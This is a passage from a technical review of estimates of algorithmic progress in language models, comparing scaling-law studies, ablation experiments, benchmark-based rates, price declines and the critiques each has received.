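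To judge which way the real bias goes, Whitfill compares the fitted $\beta$ of 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that varied the amount of data but not the algorithm. If 0.37 is right and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ stays the same, the study overstates the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. Data efficiency would double about every 7 years instead of every 0.77 years, and progress would be about 1.1x a year, slower than Moore's law. He describes this as very much a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

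One such reason is that the exponents measure slightly different things. The experimental value comes from a law that includes the irreducible loss $E$, so it applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. If that part were a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.037 in an equation without $E$. Ho and colleagues tried adding $E$ and got nearly the same exponents and a doubling time of 8.8 months. But they estimated $E$ at about zero on WikiText-103, which isn't realistic, so the check doesn't show how a realistic value would affect the results. They attribute the gap to the range of their data. Most of their models used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, and over much of that range the different scaling laws have similar slopes.

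Selection bias also can't easily explain the whole gap. Whitfill's appendix shows that selection which lowers the estimate of $\beta$ also raises the estimate of $\beta_{\text{year}}$, and the factor of nine corrects only the first error. If $g$ is the yearly growth of $\ln D$, correcting both would give

$$\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.036 - (0.37 - 0.04)\,g$$

This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, as they almost certainly did. A negative value would mean that methods got worse during a decade that included the Transformer. Other differences between the two exponents must therefore explain at least part of the gap, so the factor of nine isn't a reliable estimate of the bias. The objection still stands because the true correlation is unknown.

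In the Epoch AI post, Ho accepts Whitfill's criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", and writes that the assumption of equal quality across labs is clearly false. He adds that Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, which had little effect on the numbers. Ho still thinks that efficiency probably grows several-fold a year, partly because several different approaches give rates of that size. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, because the estimates all rely on published models, and Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all work of that kind. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much compute labs used without changing their methods, or running experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves.

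## Experiments on how language-model gains depend on scale

In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, a year of progress in methods reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models of various sizes with older and newer methods. They estimate that better methods raised efficiency about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 at the amounts of compute used for notable models, but only about 20-fold for training runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, roughly the scale of their experiments. Most of the difference comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whose advantage seems to grow with compute.

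### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started their ablations with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer that used up-to-date components. They reverted one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, far worse than that of any usable language model.

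| Change | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Updating parameters with AdamW, which adapts the step size to each parameter, instead of the classic rule (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, which marks a word's position by rotating its query and key, instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer's small network | 1.17 |
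| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

They also built a "Retro Transformer", similar to the original 2017 design, by reverting the normalisation, position encoding, SwiGLU and schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured factor was 1.33. The same calculation predicts that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9.

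Their explanation is that the components of a modern system suit each other. An old component hurts performance more in a modern system than it did in its original one, so testing components separately overstates how much each contributed.

The two shortfalls are one finding, because the 21.7x prediction includes the same 3.55x and both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. The size of the shortfall also depends on how it is measured. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from lines fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual training curves instead gives 2.7x and 5.9x, according to a footnote in the paper, and 2.7x is not far below the predicted 3.55x.

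Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found hardly any such interaction. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated a method's efficiency factor by dividing the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss by the number the modified version took to reach the same loss. If the modified version never reached that loss, they used the modified version's best loss as the target instead.

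| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. (FlashAttention does the same arithmetic with less memory traffic. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, which a FLOP count doesn't register.)

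Sanderson and colleagues had sorted methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefits come with more compute. They classed the methods in the table's first three rows as compute-independent and those in the last two as compute-dependent. In multi-query attention, a layer's parallel attention calculations share one set of keys and values, and in sparse attention the model processes each word using only some of the earlier words. The gains from both grew with size, as expected. But the combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half, so it also depended on scale.

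Two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two are weak evidence of a trend, and all the runs stopped well before the models had finished learning. The factor of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. Sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 compared with 3.54), so by the paper's definition its factor should be above 1.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

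Gundlach and colleagues covered a wider range of sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text, and chose the learning rate for each family by testing eight values at each of eleven sizes. For each family they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 as the irreducible loss, and fitted a power law to the rest:

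$$\text{LSTM:}\quad L - 1.9 = 39.7\, C^{-0.067}$$

$$\text{Transformer:}\quad L - 1.9 = 86.2\, C^{-0.093}$$

The exponent says how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and it is larger for the Transformer. Let $C_T$ be the compute at which a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with compute $C$. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the efficiency factor:

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C_T} \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4{,}200}$$

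The 0.28 is $(0.093 - 0.067)/0.093$. If the two exponents were equal, it would be zero and the factor would be the same at every scale. Instead, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the factor by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 5.3 | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
| $10^{18}$ | 4.4 | $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ | 26 |
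| $10^{20}$ | 3.7 | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 94 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.2 | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 340 |
| $10^{24}$ | 2.9 | $8.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,200 |

The paper itself reports factors of 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4, which differ slightly from the table because the published exponents are rounded. It estimates a factor of about 77x at 2017 compute levels. The largest Transformer run used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, so at least the last three rows of the table are extrapolations.

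Most of the newer components barely changed the slope. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, and switching from AdamW to SGD also had little effect on the slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as constant. That is reasonable within the range they tested, but a gap of 0.004 between exponents, if real, would multiply the modern Transformer's advantage by about 2.2 over eight orders of magnitude.

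Earlier evidence on whether architecture affects the exponent was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also had a steeper slope than LSTMs, and other work that found little difference between architectures.

### Earlier estimates of the Transformer's advantage

Gundlach and colleagues describe their 77x estimate as slightly larger than two earlier ones, the 60x they credit to Ho and colleagues and the 20x to 50x of Sanderson and colleagues. Both earlier numbers seem to come from translation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

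The 60x is apparently OpenAI's 61-fold figure from 2020, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example, not as their own estimate. Sanderson and colleagues calculated their range from the results in the original Transformer paper. The lower end compares the base Transformer's $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP with $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ for an older system. They describe the task as English-to-French, but the Transformer paper lists the older system's figure for an ensemble of convolutional systems on English-to-German. The upper end compares the big Transformer with a similar ensemble for English-to-French, which took $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. As with seq2seq, comparing with an ensemble probably overstates the gain over the best single model. Comparing the Transformer's complete training runs with those of GNMT, a single model, gives only 6x to 7x.

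Estimates of the gain from the Transformer in language modelling disagree sharply. Ho and colleagues estimate 6.6x for a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the upper end of their 95% interval is only 28.2x. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply a gain of around 200x for the Retro Transformer over an LSTM trained with that much compute. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues' equation lowers every Transformer's loss by the same percentage, which makes the gain nearly constant across scales by assumption. If the real gain grew with compute, some of it would probably appear in their fit as an effect of time or of larger models. But the 200x relies on extrapolating the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, so it isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth.

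### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent gain the paper identifies comes from how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text, while the Chinchilla formula gives 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. Later studies traced the error in Kaplan's rule to the small models used to derive it, to leaving word-embedding tables out of the parameter count, and to a fixed-length warm-up period.

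Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula for the loss, which they assumed to be correct, rather than by training models. They used the formula to work out how much worse a developer would do by following Kaplan's rule. With $10^{22}$ FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 2.23. A model with the Chinchilla balance of parameters and tokens would reach that loss with about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 3.4x less compute.

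The saving depends heavily on scale. The two rules do equally well at about $10^{19}$ FLOP, but the full formula gives a saving of 7x at $10^{23}$ FLOP and 18x at $10^{24}$. The paper's simpler approximation for large runs gives only 3x at $10^{23}$ FLOP. For 2023, the paper uses 3.7x.

Ho and colleagues found a much smaller effect, at most 4x for Google's PaLM, although PaLM used more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know what recipe many historical models used, so they don't present the 3.7x as causal evidence.

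### The total from 2012 to 2023

These pieces combine into the total as follows:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The 352x gain comes from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, and the 3.7x gain comes from then switching to the Chinchilla balance. The 2.6x gain combines about 1.3x from the newer components with 2x from mixture-of-experts designs, which split part of each layer into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2x from other papers and didn't test it. Their unrounded total is 3,360x, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

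The disagreement about Kaplan's rule doesn't affect this total. The Retro Transformer already had a near-Chinchilla balance of parameters and data, so extrapolating its curve gives the product of the first two factors, about 1,300x. Gundlach and colleagues then divided by 3.7, the gain from the Chinchilla rule, to get 352x for the Transformer. If the Chinchilla gain were larger, the Transformer gain would be smaller.

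A gain of 3,360x over eleven years is about 2.1x a year, or a doubling every 11 months, compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated. The total is about a seventh of their 22,000x extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues left out better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68x) and better data (up to 3x) because their estimates for both are very uncertain. Including both at full value would bring the total to about 17,000x.

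The total has also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version gave 6,930x for the same eleven years and 21,400x by 2025, and those larger numbers may still appear in work that cites it.

The fitted curves give a far smaller total gain at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Including the 2x for mixture-of-experts, the gain is about 14x if the LSTM has $10^{16}$ FLOP and about 30x if the Transformer does. A fair middle value is 20x, which over eleven years means a doubling time of about two and a half years, slower than Moore's law. A developer who had stayed at that scale would have gained very little from most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress.

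*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison using the earlier version's numbers. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute grew with the field, but only about every 13 months at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP. Both figures count the whole gain over an LSTM from 2017. Counting from 2012, as the paper does for its main estimate, would lengthen the doubling times to about 11 and 21 months. Forethought adds that even the gain at fixed compute comes almost entirely from the one-off switch to the Transformer.

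Forethought also argues that mixture-of-experts gains vary with scale. It cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, one estimating 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain comes from the smaller run. If 7x were right for 2023, the total would be about 11,800x, and even more of it would depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that recent mixture-of-experts methods may be scale-dependent, but those methods fall outside the period they studied.

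### How the reference algorithm changes the rate

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year but no new methods. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency factor of these models grows by 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, because an LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Compared with ordinary (dense) Transformers, the factor stays at 2x, so the rate of progress is zero.

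Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The 63% figure is how much extra compute a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would need each year. It doesn't show whether researchers are still finding better methods.

If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, that one invention in 2017 would produce a steady gain every year afterwards, because the training compute of notable models has grown by about 4.1x a year. This could also explain why progress in language modelling looks smooth in Ho and colleagues' data. An equation based on dates would count the yearly gain as progress from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the measured progress, but they don't prove it, because later published models also tended to use more compute.

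Comparisons at a fixed score, such as OpenAI's finding of a 44-fold reduction in compute for image classification, mostly avoid this problem. The older system's compute stays the same from year to year, so the measured gain can't rise just because training runs got larger. But such a comparison measures the gain at only one scale, so it may understate the benefit of methods that help more in larger runs.

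### How reliable the extrapolation is

The 1,300x advantage that the paper calculates for 2023 would require an LSTM trained with $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about $10^{17}$, so the fitted line has to hold for another seven or eight orders of magnitude of compute.

Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the predicted loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, corresponding to doubling times of 15 and 9 months. When they changed the exponents without fixing the loss at any measured point, the range was 17x to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more reliable because the wider one includes curves that contradict the measurements. In both cases, the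 two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total gain. The assumed irreducible loss affected the total much less than the exponents did.

The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, but this doesn't account for the possibility that the LSTMs were poorly set up. Apart from the learning rate, most of their settings came from a 2017 study of small LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked some of these settings. Switching off dropout improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and a single layer worked better than two. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope. They also note that SGD seemed much worse than Adam for Transformers until later work found settings that made it nearly as good.

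Context length could particularly affect these results. During training, the LSTMs propagated errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformers could connect any tokens within a span of 128. If longer spans would have helped larger LSTMs more than smaller ones, this limit made the LSTM curve too flat, and the Transformer's advantage would grow more slowly with scale than the formula predicts. However, 128 tokens is very short by current standards, and Transformers usually gain more from long contexts than LSTMs do.

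The Transformer's slope is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in a later replication of the scaling-law work. The Chinchilla study found 0.154 with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use the Chinchilla value to calculate the gain over Kaplan's rule, so they rely on two different curves for the Transformer. This affects how the total gain is divided between the two changes, but not the total.

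There are also no experiments on data, although the choice of text may affect the exponents. The LSTM represents 2012 only in its architecture. Its training recipe is from 2017 or later, so the 3,360x leaves out any improvement in LSTM training between 2012 and 2017.

Training a few larger LSTMs would be the most direct test. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, far less than a frontier run uses in 2026, the fitted curve predicts a loss of about 3.7 and an efficiency factor of about 94x. If the measured factor were still near 29x, most of the extrapolated gain would disappear.

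## Language models since 2023, measured by benchmark scores

For language models released since 2023, researchers mostly measure progress with benchmark scores instead of perplexity, and their estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold. Ho and colleagues' eight-month doubling time equals about 3-fold a year. The higher estimates may mean that progress has sped up, but benchmark scores also reflect several kinds of improvement that perplexity does not.

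### What a benchmark score adds

Perplexity is a good measure of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, use tools or work through a problem step by step before answering. This can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Perplexity also favours models whose training data resembles the test text.

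A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, so researchers can score any model on it, however its developer trained it. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many of them to track progress for longer.

Some of the improvement in these scores comes from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data, meaning data closer to the tasks developers care about, has mattered far more than most recent changes to architecture. Training models to reason at length has also helped. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. However, these models write much longer answers, and the extra compute per answer offsets part of the saving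 in training compute.

Distillation makes efficiency gains harder to measure. In one early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only the small model's training gives an efficiency factor of more than 30. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether the larger model would have been trained anyway.

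Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which raises scores without an equal improvement elsewhere.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

The Rosetta Stone paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Anson Ho's team gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

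where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the equation for image classifiers. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, and the best available models have improved by about 0.55 a year.

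To separate better methods from more compute, Ho's team assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

Here $b_m$ stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average was 0.168. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, leaving out those known to be distilled. The yearly efficiency factor is then

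$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

which is a doubling time of between four and five months. The result depends heavily on $k$:

| How $k$ was estimated | $k$ | Yearly efficiency factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7 to 50) |
| All models, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 (implied) | 20 (7 to 40) |

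A low $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes little to capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement, and each unit of improvement also corresponds to more compute. Ho's team were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The last two rows of the table show that, as in the work on perplexity, it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Fitting a line without release dates attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, which lowers the estimate to 2.7x. Adding the release date should correct this, but the regression can't reliably separate the effects of compute and date, and the estimate rises to 20x.

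Ho's team also ran two checks that don't require $k$. For the first, they grouped models whose capabilities were within 0.3 of each other and measured how quickly the least compute used in each group fell. The ten groups gave reductions of 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. Models with capabilities from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300x, while those from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10x, even though the two groups overlap. The groups are also wide enough that a model at the bottom can seem very efficient compared with one at the top, because a capability difference of 0.3 is worth about 6 times the compute at the average $k$.

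The second check held compute roughly constant and measured how fast capability rose. The median was 0.4 a year, which at the average $k$ would be about 11x. Both medians are above 6x, but Ho's team trust these checks less than their main estimate. In their example of what can go wrong, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, an xAI model, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, the annual reduction would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold.

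To test for benchmark-specific training, they compared benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported results on with benchmarks the companies hadn't reported on. Models appeared 0.12 more capable on the first kind, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. At the average $k$, though, that difference is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. If the whole gap had opened over two years, removing it could lower the estimate from 6x to about 4x a year.

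### Catch-up progress

MIRI's analysis examines how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability with less compute after someone first achieves it. MIRI calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given level of compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is achievable, may know how others reached it, and can train on the earlier model's output. MIRI therefore includes distilled models, which the main Rosetta Stone estimate excludes.

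The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks, and most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI. For each score level, MIRI listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

| Score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly reduction in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
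| 5 | 7 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9x | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26x | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16x | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x | 8 |
| 50, 55 and 60 | 2 each | 2x, 11x and 6x | 0 |

The weights reflect MIRI's own judgement of how much to trust each level. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57x a year, which MIRI rounds to 60x. The median gives 16x.

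Most of the difference comes from the 30,000x at level 45. Excluding that level lowers the weighted average to 25x, and excluding level 25 too lowers it to 17x. The data for level 45 cover less than seven months, beginning with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. MIRI acknowledges that methods didn't improve that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a slope of about 3,000x a year, so Grok 3 isn't the only cause of the high estimate. The median is a better summary of these data because one extreme level barely affects it.

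The method can also show progress where there is none. The record for least compute can only fall, and if compute estimates contain random errors, the models whose compute is most underestimated are the most likely to set records. As more models come out, the lowest estimate tends to drop even if methods stay the same. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave a rate of about 200x a year because a few compute figures were wrong.

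As a check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model is more expensive to use, because it costs about as much per token to run and uses many more tokens per answer. The two models performed about equally well before post-training, so reasoning training doesn't explain all of the reduction.

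Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, criticised the analysis in the discussion below MIRI's post. He argued that two compute-heavy models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the results. He withdrew that claim after MIRI reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and the same median of 16x. He agrees that 3x is too low, but still thinks the method overstates catch-up progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to rely on long reasoning.

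The remaining disagreement is fairly small. MIRI estimates 20x a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. For one score level, Shah predicted a reduction of about 13x between September 2025 and September 2026. Checking either forecast would require scores from the 2025 version of the index, since MIRI expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression predicts scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from training compute, release period and developer. Unlike Ho and colleagues' equation, it allows some companies to have better methods than others. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5x between the first and last periods, or about 3.4x a year.

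In the same data, the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold with small developers included. A model had reached that score by January 2023, so these reductions took at most 26 months and equal at least 6x and 63x a year. The average model improved much more slowly than the models that set these records. Mertens and colleagues also found that a developer's most efficient models (the 90th percentile) used compute 41 times as efficiently as its least efficient ones (the 10th percentile). Any method that tracks the model that needs the least compute selects from the efficient end of that range.

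### Falling prices

Developers rarely disclose training compute, but they do publish prices for using their models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then estimated how quickly this cost fell for a given score:

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\!\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) + \beta_2\, t$$

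where $y$ is the benchmark score and $t$ is time in years. The price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. For models that offered the lowest price for their performance, it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and October 2025.

Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or when chips become cheaper. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the price decline for these models by the decline in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year from better algorithms.

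The 3x estimate is for inference, not training. Developers can cut inference costs by training a smaller model for longer, which may increase training compute. The estimate also includes any savings from using chips more fully, and it relies on the assumption that competition kept profit margins on open models about constant.

The decline also varied with performance. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3x with experiments that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware, but that gain took from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8x a year if spread over two years.

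In MIRI's own figures, the price per token fell 82-fold a year by its weighting and 37-fold at the median. The cost per benchmark fell much more slowly, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question. MIRI treats this slower decline as modest evidence for a lower rate of catch-up progress.

### How much comes from new algorithms

By late 2026 there was still no agreed rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Ho points out that his own figure looks strange over a longer period. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, so 10x a year would mean a roughly million-fold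 gain between two fairly similar architectures.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the apparent agreement among several well-known estimates is misleading. The three he considers are the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year, and the 3x from falling prices. He attributes the halving time mostly to scale-dependent gains from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. He accepts the 3x estimate but thinks it comes mainly from distilling ever better large models into small ones.

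Byrnes objects that Amodei's figure probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger system uses only 40% of its capacity instead of 60%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the company's total compute already includes the new chips at 60%, so multiplying it by that gain would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes also argues that such optimisation can't continue exponentially, since no chip can exceed 100% of its capacity.

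Byrnes estimates that the core learning method has improved by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. His estimate includes roughly 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5x for several smaller changes and 2x for methods that earlier studies omitted. He considers methods that allow longer contexts very important but can't put a number on them. He writes that he has no experience of training language models, so his figures are best read as an informed outsider's guess.

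He tests his account on nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts its training cost at 73 dollars, compared with about 43,000 dollars for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests the following split of this roughly 600-fold reduction over seven years:

$$6 \text{ (hardware)} \times 5 \text{ (algorithms)} \times 2.5 \text{ (optimisation)} \times 8 \text{ (data)} = 600$$

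Only the algorithms and data would reduce the FLOP needed. Together they would reduce it by a factor of 40, so efficiency would double about every 16 months, but with the algorithms alone it would double only every three years. Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, and he didn't measure them.

The nanoGPT speedrun is another contest at about GPT-2's scale. Participants train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Because the test text is also fixed, it is harder to win with data suited to a particular benchmark. But like the CIFAR-10 contest, the speedrun measures time rather than FLOP. Byrnes notes that updating the software library once made training 9% faster. In a later post, METR (2026) estimates that each 1% improvement takes very roughly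 2,500 dollars of human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 175,000 dollars, though improvements usually get harder to find.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the contribution of data directly. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked by Reddit users, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

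| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency factor | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 39 months |
| Newer data | 12x | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x | 18 months |

The measured total gain is only 15x, compared with about 44x if the gains from recipe and data were independent and multiplied. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding separate effects for recipe and data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But they measured that variation at one level of compute, so savings in compute need not multiply. Given the 15x total, a developer who already had the newest data would reduce compute by only about another 1.25x by switching to the newest recipe.

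The result for recipes is close to Byrnes's guess for nanochat, but both describe small models that already use the Transformer. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones can learn from mediocre text without losing much. They also think newer recipes may help mainly by keeping very large training runs stable, which a small experiment can't show. Scores also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests had little to do with those subjects.

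Progress has also been uneven across tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier models still fitted later ones closely, which suggests that better methods did very little to raise the scores achievable with a given amount of compute, but the limit kept rising in mathematics. Mertens and colleagues also found a larger efficiency gain on competition mathematics (11x) than on MMLU-Pro (7.5x), and suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

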